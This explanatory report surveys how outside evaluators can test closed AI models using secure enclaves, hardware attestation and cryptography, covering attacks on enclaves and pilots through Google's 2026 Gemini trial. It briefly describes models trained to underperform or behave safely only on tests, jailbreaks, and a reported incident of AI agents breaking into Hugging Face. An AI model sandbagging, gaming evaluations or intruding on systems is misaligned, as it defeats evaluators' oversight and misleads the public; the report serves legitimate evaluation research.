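# Trusted third-party hosts and cryptographic attestation for outside access to AI models

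## Why outside access to a closed model needs guarantees on both sides

External evaluation of an AI model means testing or auditing by an organisation other than the company that built it. Governments and AI companies use such evaluations to learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, whether its safeguards hold up under attack, and whether the company's claims about it are true. Arranging this is easy for an open model, because anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and test it in private. But most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that their developers don't release the weights, because anyone with a copy and the code to run it would have the model.

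Whoever operates the machine that runs a closed model during a test can normally see both the model and the test. One remedy is hardware that gives both sides verifiable evidence of which software ran. The other is to rely on institutions, either by having a government institute or neutral body run the model or by binding the parties through contracts and law. Whether institutions can replace the hardware depends on what each side needs.

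### The parties to a test

An institute might write a few hundred questions about dangerous pathogens, keep both the questions and the answer key off the internet, and want to know how many of the questions a company's unreleased model can answer. Here the company is the developer, the institute is the evaluator, and the host is whoever operates the machines that run the model during the test. The developer is usually also the host, and the institute sends its questions through an API, an interface that passes prompts to the model and returns its answers.

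The developer may in turn rent its machines from a cloud provider. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a provider can, in theory, look at all the data on its computers. It can also run a different program from the one the customer requested and send back false results. Some processors can set up an enclave, an isolated environment whose memory the machine's operator should be unable to read, but anyone who uses an enclave also relies on the chip maker.

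### What each level of access gives an evaluator, and a thief

Outside access to a model varies widely, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into three levels.

With black-box access, the institute can send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, but cannot see the model's internals. This can be enough to find a dangerous capability, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists, because nobody can test more than a small fraction of the possible inputs. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Black-box access can also be misused. Charnock and colleagues include in this level access to a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests,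 and they note that a malicious evaluator could use one for help with a cyberattack.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. These save the institute many queries. Suppose the model answers a multiple-choice question immediately with a letter from A to D, and is right half the time. Estimating that rate from 100 repeated queries gives a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or five percentage points. The log-probabilities give the rate from a single query, with no sampling error. However, a thief could use the same log-probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture. Grey-box access also includes fine-tuning, which is further training on data that the evaluator chooses and can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden.

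White-box access gives evaluators full access to the model, including its activations (the intermediate values it computes), its gradients (how its output would shift if its weights or inputs changed) and the ability to train it with objectives of their own design. Evaluators can then look inside the model for signs of deception, or for behaviour that no prompt has triggered. At this level, reverse engineering might also recover internal parameters or even weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) adds an intermediate case, "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. Much of the engineering in this field tries to let evaluators study weights without possessing them.

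The most systematic attempt to set access against risk comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and on 39 experts to rate how far each type of access helps each type of attack. "High" means that the access is a primary mechanism, without which the attack would be much harder. "Medium" means that it meaningfully helps, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited. These are their ratings for access to the model itself:

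| Type of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not rated | High | High | Medium |

Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer made a model to build a similar one, and a jailbreak is a way past a model's safety controls. Someone who can only query a model can still steal it through distillation, which means collecting its answers in bulk and training a copy on them. Hurel and colleagues conclude that every type of access carries some risk and that the ability to change a model's internals carries the most.

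The ratings are expert judgements that the taskforce calls indicative. Google supported the project financially. The project covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not regulators or law enforcement, so it offers no rating for inspectors with legal powers. The taskforce's risk categories also omit the risk to evaluators that a developer reads their tests.

### The mutual privacy problem

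Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most work on access has this blind spot, and they state the two-sided conflict in terms of sets. Let I_M be everything the model's owner knows, and I_E everything the evaluator knows. Each party has a private set, P_M or P_E, that it wants to keep from the other. The owner wants P_M ∩ I_E to be empty, and the evaluator wants P_E ∩ I_M to be empty. Each party also has a required set: R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists when one party's private set overlaps the other's required set. It is mutual when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty. (The paper's gloss in words reverses the meaning of P_M ∩ R_E. By the definitions, it contains whatever the evaluator needs and the owner wants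 to hide.)

In the biology example, P_M contains the model's weights, architecture, training methods and safeguard-free version. The institute's required set R_E also contains that version, because refusals would otherwise hide what the model knows. R_E also includes some assurance about which version the institute is testing and, preferably, log-probabilities. So P_M ∩ R_E contains at least the safeguard-free version, and more if the institute wants to examine the model's internals.

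On the other side, P_E contains the questions, the answer key and perhaps the scoring method. The developer's required set R_M contains assurance that the institute is staying within the agreed bounds and protecting what it learns. Bucknall and colleagues argue that P_E and R_M overlap indirectly. The developer doesn't need the questions themselves, but the natural way to check on the institute is to watch what it does, and anyone who watches sees the questions.

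The definitions also show why plain disclosure cannot resolve the conflict. Once the evaluator has received everything in R_E, all of R_E lies inside I_E, so anything in P_M ∩ R_E also lies in P_M ∩ I_E, which the owner wanted empty. One party then has to give something up, unless they can replace the contested item with something that serves the same purpose, as they often can. The institute doesn't need the weights themselves if it can get trustworthy answers computed from them. The developer could do without watching the institute if it had other evidence that the institute was behaving. P_E ∩ R_M is the easier of the two sets to empty this way, because the developer requires an assurance there, not the questions themselves.

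### Why an API exposes the tests and a copy exposes the weights

An ordinary API sends the institute's questions to the developer's machines as readable text. The developer could then train on them, by accident or on purpose, and the next score would measure memorisation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a worse possibility for safety tests, in which a developer that knows the tests trains its model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to recognise the official test, and weakened the emission controls whenever it detected no test. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the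 system throughout.

Developers usually protect an evaluator's data by promising zero data retention, which means storing neither prompts nor outputs. Trask and colleagues accept that such promises, backed by contracts, have long kept outside tests confidential, but they object that the evaluator has to trust the developer and that data can still leak by accident. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a policy at all.

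Some evaluators already assume that a provider's promise not to retain test questions won't fully prevent leaks. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs puzzle tests of abstract reasoning, requires zero-retention agreements from every provider it tests, but still calls the questions it sends to outside APIs "semi-private" because it expects limited leakage over time. For its competition, it keeps a separate set of 120 tasks that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as "fully private and theoretically free from leakage".

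In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on condition that it could keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days, and ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Anthropic explains on its *Covered Models* page that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. That is a defensible reason to keep records, but ARC Prize's tests lose value if Anthropic keeps them. ARC Prize has since listed scores for the later Claude Fable 5.2, dated November 9, 2026, and Anthropic now offers eligible customers zero retention for a limited time. Neither organisation explains on its page what they agreed, but any such agreement would still be a promise about machines that ARC Prize cannot inspect.

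The institute could avoid all this by running the model on its own computers. But it would then hold a complete copy of the weights, and the developer would have to rely on the institute's security and good faith. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. LLaMA was a research model, and leaking a leading commercial model would be a far larger loss. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark.

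Some people disagree that tests should stay hidden from developers. After an early audit by ARC, the evaluator now called METR, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues respond that evaluators can get most of that benefit from deeper access and better information about the model, though they will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew. This is persuasive for a fixed question set, where the developer mostly helps by setting the model up properly. It is less persuasive for open-ended probing, where knowing the model's quirks might change where an evaluator looks.

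### Five guarantees

Secrecy in both directions is necessary for a sound evaluation and still not enough. A test can keep every secret and be worthless, because it ran on the wrong model or asked too little. Five guarantees cover the ground:

| Guarantee | What it promises | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight secrecy | Nobody gains a copy of the weights through the evaluation | The developer, and the public if the model is dangerous |
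| Test secrecy | The developer does not learn the tests | The evaluator, and anyone who relies on later scores |
| Model identity | The tested model is the one named in the results or deployed to users | The evaluator and everyone who reads the results |
| Faithful execution | The agreed test ran, and nobody altered its results | Whichever party does not control the machine, and readers |
| Adequate scope | The evaluator could examine what its question required | The evaluator, and those who act on its findings |

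Outside testers may not be testing the model they think they are, even when the developer intends no deceit. Anthropic's filters screened each prompt to Claude Fable 5, and in the company's own apps a flagged prompt went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Through the API, flagged prompts were refused. Vals AI, a testing company, reported that nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused. On a set of graduate-level science questions, its score for the model was 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56 percent when each refusal counted as a failure. An institute testing the model on biology questions would have measured mostly the filter, or the wrong model. A developer could also substitute a model deliberately. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers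 have a commercial incentive to submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more useful one. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it, but this helps only if somebody can check that the identifier belongs to the model that is running.

Whichever party does not control the machine needs assurance that the evaluation is run faithfully. If the developer hosts, the institute has to trust that the answers it receives came from the model. If the institute hosts, the developer has to trust the institute to run the test properly. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, notes that the owner of the test data "must be trusted to perform the evaluation correctly". A developer facing a damaging score from a test it cannot inspect has a fair interest in knowing that the test ran as agreed.

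Outside evaluators need a guarantee of adequate scope, which discussions of secrecy tend to leave out. Scope includes both the time allowed and the choice of what to examine. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release is too late for risks that arise while a company is already using a model internally. Apollo's example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models; the behaviour behind it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also argues that many risks depend on the company's monitoring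 and procedures, which evaluators can't assess by questioning a model. It wants "embedded" evaluators with the same access as employees, but it has an interest in this proposal because it has taken steps to become such an evaluator.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, adds that evaluators should disclose the nature of their access, since readers otherwise cannot tell how much weight to give a clean result. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), judges that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

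## What hardware attestation proves and whom it still relies on

An enclave lets the institute and the developer check a machine that neither can look inside. The machine's processor measures the loaded software and signs a report of the result, which each side checks before sending anything secret. Several of these steps depend on companies that take no part in the evaluation.

### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

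Trask and colleagues describe a process that starts in the factory, where the maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Intel and AMD both sell server processors with enclaves of this kind, which Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP.

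When the host starts an enclave, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. The chip also records hashes of the software the enclave is running. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Each layer of software hashes the next before handing control to it, from the firmware (the low-level code that starts the machine) through the operating system to the evaluation program. The chip puts the hashes into a report and signs it.

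Suppose the institute wants to send its pathogen questions to such an enclave. It takes four steps:

1. It sends the enclave a fresh random number, which has to appear in the report. Otherwise the host could replay an old report from a day when the machine was running honest software.
2. It checks the report's signature against the maker's certificate.
3. It compares every hash in the report with the hash of the software it agreed to.
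4. It takes from the report a public key that the enclave generated at start-up, and uses it to set up an encrypted connection. Only the enclave holds the matching private key, so the host can carry the questions but cannot read them.

If any check fails, the institute sends nothing. The developer follows the same steps before sending the weights and can automate them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a key-management service that allows decryption only when the request comes from an enclave with the right attestation.

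Large models also need GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains that Nvidia's H100 GPU has its own identity key and produces its own attestation. The enclave's start-up program should fetch that attestation and encrypt the link between the processor and the GPU. Both sides then have to check certificates from two manufacturers, the processor's and Nvidia's, and they have more devices to check when a model is too big for one GPU.

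The fourth step has a known weakness. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a connection to an attested machine. None prevented a diversion, in which a user verifies a genuine machine and then encrypts data to a compromised one. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the problem affects real products, including Meta's private AI system for WhatsApp. The problem arises because attestation establishes which software is running but not where the machine is.

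### Why outsiders must be able to rebuild the software

A matching hash shows that the enclave is running a particular program, but not what that program does. The program could copy the institute's questions to the developer. The institute therefore needs the source code, and needs to know that this code produced the program with that hash.

Reproducible builds let outsiders check that the attested program matches its published source code. Trask and colleagues want every layer above the chip's firmware to be built from public source code by a process that gives the same result, bit for bit, each time. The institute can then build the program itself, hash it and compare the result with the attested hash, or leave this to someone it trusts. If a different program has been substituted, a single honest rebuilder can expose it by publishing the mismatch.

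Most software does not meet this standard, because builds tend to include details specific to the machine or the particular run. Gloria Z describes a common fallback, in which a trusted build service such as GitHub Actions signs a statement that a given program came from given source code. This is workable, but it adds GitHub to the companies the institute has to trust. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their Gemini pilot also fell short. Its operating system builds used private signing keys as inputs, so outsiders could not repeat them.

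Attestation can also conflict with secrecy, because the code that runs a commercial model may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose that the developer hide the sensitive parts while the enclave checks that the hidden code calls only functions on an approved list, such as the basic arithmetic in an open-source library. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so the hidden code can't either. The evaluator can hide parts of its scoring method in the same way. This works well for keeping tests secret, but it does less to prove which model is being tested, because hidden code that leaks nothing could still differ from the code that serves customers.

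### Whom the proof still relies on

Attestation relies most on the chip maker. As Gloria Z points out, whoever holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could produce valid reports for any software without owning the chip. So the maker has to generate the keys properly, guard its certificates, and build a chip that measures software accurately.

Outsiders can check little of this. The firmware closest to the hardware is closed, and Trask and colleagues accept that users have to trust its maker. They think the danger is limited because the attestation report's signing key depends on the firmware version, which lets a verifier refuse old versions, and because every customer gets the same firmware, which makes it hard to target one of them. Even invited reviewers may not see everything. When Google reviewed version 1.5 of Intel's TDX, its team did not have the source code for one component.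 For GPUs, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that the proprietary design and lack of transparency pose significant challenges for security researchers.

Someone also has to check the attestation report. Ideally each party does this for itself, but in the Gemini pilot Google's services signed and verified the report, even though Google was both the developer and the cloud provider.

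Security also depends on the code inside the enclave. A flaw in any layer can undo the protection, and the measurement can miss things. Gloria Z notes that Trail of Bits, the security firm that audited the WhatsApp system, heavily emphasised incomplete measurement. If a setting affects how a program behaves but is not included in the hash, the host can alter that behaviour without changing the attestation report.

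In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar found several such gaps in Venice, a service that offers encrypted access to AI models. The gateway machine built some of its code at start-up instead of running a fixed program with a known hash. The enclave might have contained an administrator's login key, which the attestation would not have revealed. The measured claims did not cover the model's weights or the software that served them. Bednar still thinks the attestation is substantially better evidence than a promise not to keep records. That seems right, but it would not have helped an evaluator determine which model had answered.

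All of this assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that cheating is still possible with an enclave, but requires both companies. Bednar argues that a chip maker would never hand signing keys to a small AI service, because discovery would destroy the chip maker's reputation. That argument is persuasive for small services but less so for the biggest clouds and AI developers, which are among the chip makers' most important customers. Gloria Z thinks collusion "may not be so far-fetched" when national security or trillions of dollars are at stake. The assumption is weaker still when one company has several roles. Google's design for private AI, for example, includes enclaves on TPUs, the AI chips it designs. If an institute tested a Google model on those chips in Google's cloud, Google would be the developer, the cloud provider and the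 designer of the AI chip.

### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

Enclaves encrypt memory so that even someone with physical access to the server sees only scrambled data. But Intel and AMD gave up some protections to cover the very large memories of modern servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that identical data at the same memory address is always scrambled the same way, so an observer can look for repeats. The processor also cannot check whether the data it reads back is current. Researchers have exploited both weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module.

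In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private company made public an attack based on the repeats. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that their equipment, much of it second-hand, cost under $1,000, where earlier work had cited about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. The team extracted keys from Intel machines with fully up-to-date protection, which let them sign any report they liked, for software running outside any enclave. They also presented the attestation of an Nvidia GPU in another computer as their own, and extracted signing keys from a program inside an enclave on AMD's newest server chips. A host could use such a stolen key to show the institute a flawless report and then read its questions, or to show the developer one and keep the weights.

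Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel repeated in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement that it considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, and it told the researchers that no update could change the encryption in its current processors. AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* bulletin lists updates from December 2025 against a different physical attack, even though AMD considers that attack outside its threat model too.

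*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) followed in September with an attack based on stale data. An interposer built from $159 of parts blocks updates to memory, so the processor keeps using old contents that the attacker chose. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the board and, again, control of the server's software. On Intel's TDX, the researchers started their own rogue enclave, replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program, and obtained a validly signed report. They also read the memory of another customer's enclave, though they demonstrated this only in TDX's default mode (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). The forged report also worked in the stricter optional mode, which Intel had recommended a year earlier as extra protection against Battering RAM, an older interposer attack.

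The risk from these attacks depends on who can reach the machine. If the developer runs the enclave in its own data centre, it has the physical access and control of software that the attacks require, so the institute's tests are at risk. If the institute runs the enclave instead, the developer's model weights are at risk. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list data-centre staff, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by a government as possible routes of attack.

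These chips don't meet the standard for protecting the most dangerous models. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of its report, the research organisation RAND strongly recommends enclaves for securing model weights against the most capable attackers, including states, provided the enclaves include protection against physical attack. Intel and AMD say their server enclaves don't fully provide this protection.

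Most proposed remedies rely on keeping the hardware physically secure. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only processors known to be in physically secure places, and *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in a cloud provider's guarded data centres are harder to attack. Intel (2025) says that users "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting", and that platform owners can identify the machines they control during attestation. These measures are sensible, but they all require the institute to trust whoever controls the building. Protection against physical attacks therefore currently depends on the trust in the operator that attestation was meant to make unnecessary.

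### Attacks that need no physical access

Other recent attacks need only control of the host's software, which enclaves were designed to withstand. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of AMD enclaves and forge their reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, it succeeded every time. AMD issued patches, but the researchers had told the company in August 2025, so for eight months users could rely on a valid report from an affected machine less than they thought. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) presented another software-only attack on the same part of AMD's design, with similar results.

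Intel (2026) issued updates in August for TDX firmware flaws that it rated high severity. An earlier notice, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), concerns a paper claiming that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from the pattern of an enclave's memory use, without breaking the encryption. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidance when they write the software that runs inside the enclave. In an evaluation, that makes whoever wrote the code that runs the model and the test responsible for this protection.

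Makers can fix many software flaws with an update, and a careful verifier then refuses reports from machines that lack it. This works only if a machine running old firmware cannot forge a report from newer firmware. AMD tries to ensure this with a chain of hashes. For each layer of firmware, the chip starts from a root secret s₂₅₅ and repeatedly computes sᵢ₋₁ = Hash(sᵢ). Firmware of version v receives a secret derived from sᵥ. Because nobody can reverse the hash, an attacker who breaks version 5 can compute the secrets of version 4 and below but cannot sign as version 6.

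Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, got around this on Milan, AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, by extracting the root secret, s₂₅₅, without physical access. Anyone who has it can compute every later value in the hash chain and forge a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released. AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack first exploits a flaw that was already public. This is a weak answer, since the hash chain exists to keep a break in old firmware from endangering reports from newer versions. An institute could reasonably refuse all reports from Milan processors.

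Attestation is still useful despite these limits. With an ordinary API, a developer could read the institute's questions just by looking at its own records, whereas with an enclave it would have to mount a deliberate attack that is difficult to explain away as an accident. But the institute has to follow security news and update its list of acceptable machines, because a report that passed every check in March may no longer be trustworthy in October.

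### What a valid report leaves unproved

Even if the hardware works perfectly, a valid report describes one enclave on one occasion. The institute may learn that a certain file of weights answered its questions and that nobody altered the score, but not whether customers get the same weights.

Publishing a hash of the weights helps outsiders check that the deployed model is the one that was tested. Before the test, the developer announces H = Hash(weights), which reveals nothing useful about the weights. The evaluation enclave hashes the weights it loads and includes the result in its report, so the institute can state that its findings apply to the model with hash H. If the machines that serve customers also run in enclaves and attest to H, users or an auditor can confirm that they are getting the tested model. If those machines offer no attestation, an inspector who later obtained the deployed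 weights could still hash them and compare the result with H.

Gloria Z warns that a careless hashing scheme can let two quite different models share a hash without anyone breaking the hash function. This could happen if the scheme doesn't fix the order of the numbers or hashes the weights too early in loading. For example, developers often round a model's weights to save memory, and a hash taken before rounding doesn't cover the weights that run. Conversely, any update to the weights, whether trivial or dangerous, produces an entirely new hash. A hash of the weights also leaves out the instructions and filters around the model, so Claude Fable 5 could have had identical weights in every setting and still refused the biology questions in some of them.

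Attestation also doesn't show whether the test was any good. It can show that 300 questions ran as agreed, but the report would be equally valid if those questions were badly chosen.

Attestation also cannot show that no other model exists. Gloria Z notes that a host could start a second enclave on the same machine, with a different model or no monitoring, and the first enclave could not detect it. Hiding even a small share of a site's computing capacity could matter. If the owner of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, hid 1 percent of the capacity, the hidden GPUs could perform 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 10²⁴ in a little under four months (10⁷ seconds). A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses 10²⁴ operations as its strict threshold. To detect the hidden capacity, an auditor would need evidence about the whole site,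 such as its power use and network traffic. In an ordinary evaluation, a developer could similarly withhold a stronger internal model, and no report from the enclave would reveal it.

### Methods that need no trusted chip

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from their combined data while each keeps its own data private. For example, two millionaires might want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. Trask and colleagues explain that they could use an enclave for this, but they could also rely on mathematics alone. In one common method, the developer splits each weight w into two shares, a random number r and the remainder w − r, calculated so that neither share reveals anything by itself. The developer keeps one share and gives the other to the institute, which splits its questions in the same way. Both sides then compute on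 their shares and combine only the shares of the final answer. Addition is fast, but multiplying two secret numbers generally requires the parties to exchange messages, and a large model performs billions of multiplications for each word it produces. A related technique, homomorphic encryption, computes directly on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not yet usable at the scale and speed AI models need. Simpler versions of multi-party computation also assume that everyone follows the rules, and none of them by itself shows that the developer put in the right weights.

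A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. The developer could prove the statement "I have weights with hash H, and on this question they produce this answer" while keeping the weights secret. The institute would check the proof with ordinary software and would not need to trust the developer's machines or any chip maker. The proof would be strong evidence that the answer came from the stated model, run correctly, but it would not keep the test secret from the developer, who has to see the question to compute the answer. Gloria Z writes that producing such proofs also slows a model down by several orders of magnitude. At a thousandfold slowdown, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take almost three hours. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of their enclave at less than 5 percent.

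## Enclave evaluations tried so far, from GPT-2 to Gemini

The earliest trials of enclaves for evaluating language models used public models, so nobody would have lost anything if the protection had failed. In the summer of 2026, Google let two outside organizations use secret prompts to test one of its proprietary models in an enclave.

### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, open-source software that lets one organisation run approved code on another's data without seeing the data. In 2024 OpenMined tested it in a joint evaluation with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's private models. Five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's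 confidential data.

Each organisation kept its asset on its own server and offered a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mocks, then submitted it with rules for how the real assets could be used. Staff on both sides reviewed and approved the code. The real model and questions left their servers only after this approval, travelling over encrypted connections to an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud that combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The enclave ran the code, sent the results only to the researcher and shut down.

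*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) puts the run at under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave. OpenMined reports a shorter time of 28 minutes and 3 seconds to prepare and approve the evaluation with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The other 96 percent or so was human work, even though neither side had a real secret to protect.

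The trial exposed some things that a real evaluation would need to hide. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which is a trade secret for most commercial models. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, though not its questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* later acknowledged that the trial had missed the central milestone of two organisations protecting assets that were actually confidential.

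Beers and Toner concluded that the foundational research problems were solved and that larger models would mainly require engineering. That conclusion was reasonable for the approval process, which the trial tested, but optimistic for the enclaves themselves. Nobody in the trial tried to break an enclave, and researchers have since forged attestations on the same family of AMD processors.

### Attestable Audits and the price of a CPU enclave

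Even a perfectly secret test does not tell users whether they are getting the model that passed it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that carries the result through to the user. It has three stages, each in an enclave:

1. **Preparation.** If the model M is too big for the audit enclave, the developer loads it into another enclave, which makes a compressed version M_q. This enclave signs a statement linking Hash(M) to Hash(M_q).
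2. **Audit.** The developer uploads M_q and the auditor uploads its code and test data, all encrypted. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result, R. It then signs a statement linking R to the hashes of the model, code and data, and publishes this in a public log.
3. **Use.** A user sends an encrypted prompt to an enclave that has checked its own model's hash against the log. The answer comes back with a signed statement linking the prompt, the answer, the model and R.

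The last stage guarantees the model's identity. A user who receives a dangerous answer can therefore prove to a regulator that it came from a model that passed the audit, which is evidence that the audit was bad. The preparation stage offers a weaker guarantee, since it proves that M_q came from M but not that the two behave alike.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions covering many subjects, the compressed model scored 51.4 percent in the enclave, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9 percent on an ordinary GPU. The two runs also used slightly different settings, but an auditor who tests a compressed model for dangerous knowledge could underestimate what the full model knows.

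The prototype was also expensive. These are its costs and speeds, measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes:

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| No enclave, GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

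By the paper's figures, the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary CPU (5.80 / 2.61) and about 48 times as much as a GPU (5.80 / 0.12). The paper's introduction gives the GPU multiple as 21.7, but that is the ratio between the ordinary CPU and the GPU (2.61 / 0.12).

Very little of this came from the secrecy itself. On the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10 percent slower. Its cost doubled mainly because it needed a larger machine and could use only half of that machine's cores. The remaining factor of about 22 came from running the model without a GPU, which the Nitro technology required. To produce each token, a model multiplies numbers by nearly all of its weights. A GPU does thousands of these multiplications at once and reads the weights from much faster memory, while a general-purpose processor works through them on a few cores.

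A confidential GPU keeps most of that speed because the calculations inside it run normally. The delay comes from encrypting the traffic between the processor and the GPU. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) notes that this delay is small if data rarely moves between the two.

Estimates of the performance lost to confidential computing vary. The figure of under 5 percent that Trask and colleagues give for the Gemini pilot comes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post, not the pilot itself. Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, measured losses of 13 to 25 percent when serving models on Nvidia's newer B300 GPU. It found that the relative loss grows with each generation because the GPUs get faster and the encrypted path does not. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that changes to software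 and settings remove most of the loss. Even without those changes, losing a quarter of a GPU's output would raise the price per token by only a third. Schnabl and colleagues expected about fivefold overhead for a GPU version of their system, which now looks too pessimistic.

### Google's 2026 pilot

Google's pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model of its generation, which was then about a year old. It ran on a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, in a Google Cloud machine with Intel's TDX. OpenMined supplied the software.

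The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons had held these prompts in reserve, and no model had processed them. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate evaluation with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.

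Trask and colleagues describe the procedure, from launch to results, as follows:

1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. The only special power this gives it is to switch the enclave off.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed report of its software and checks it.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and the benchmark.
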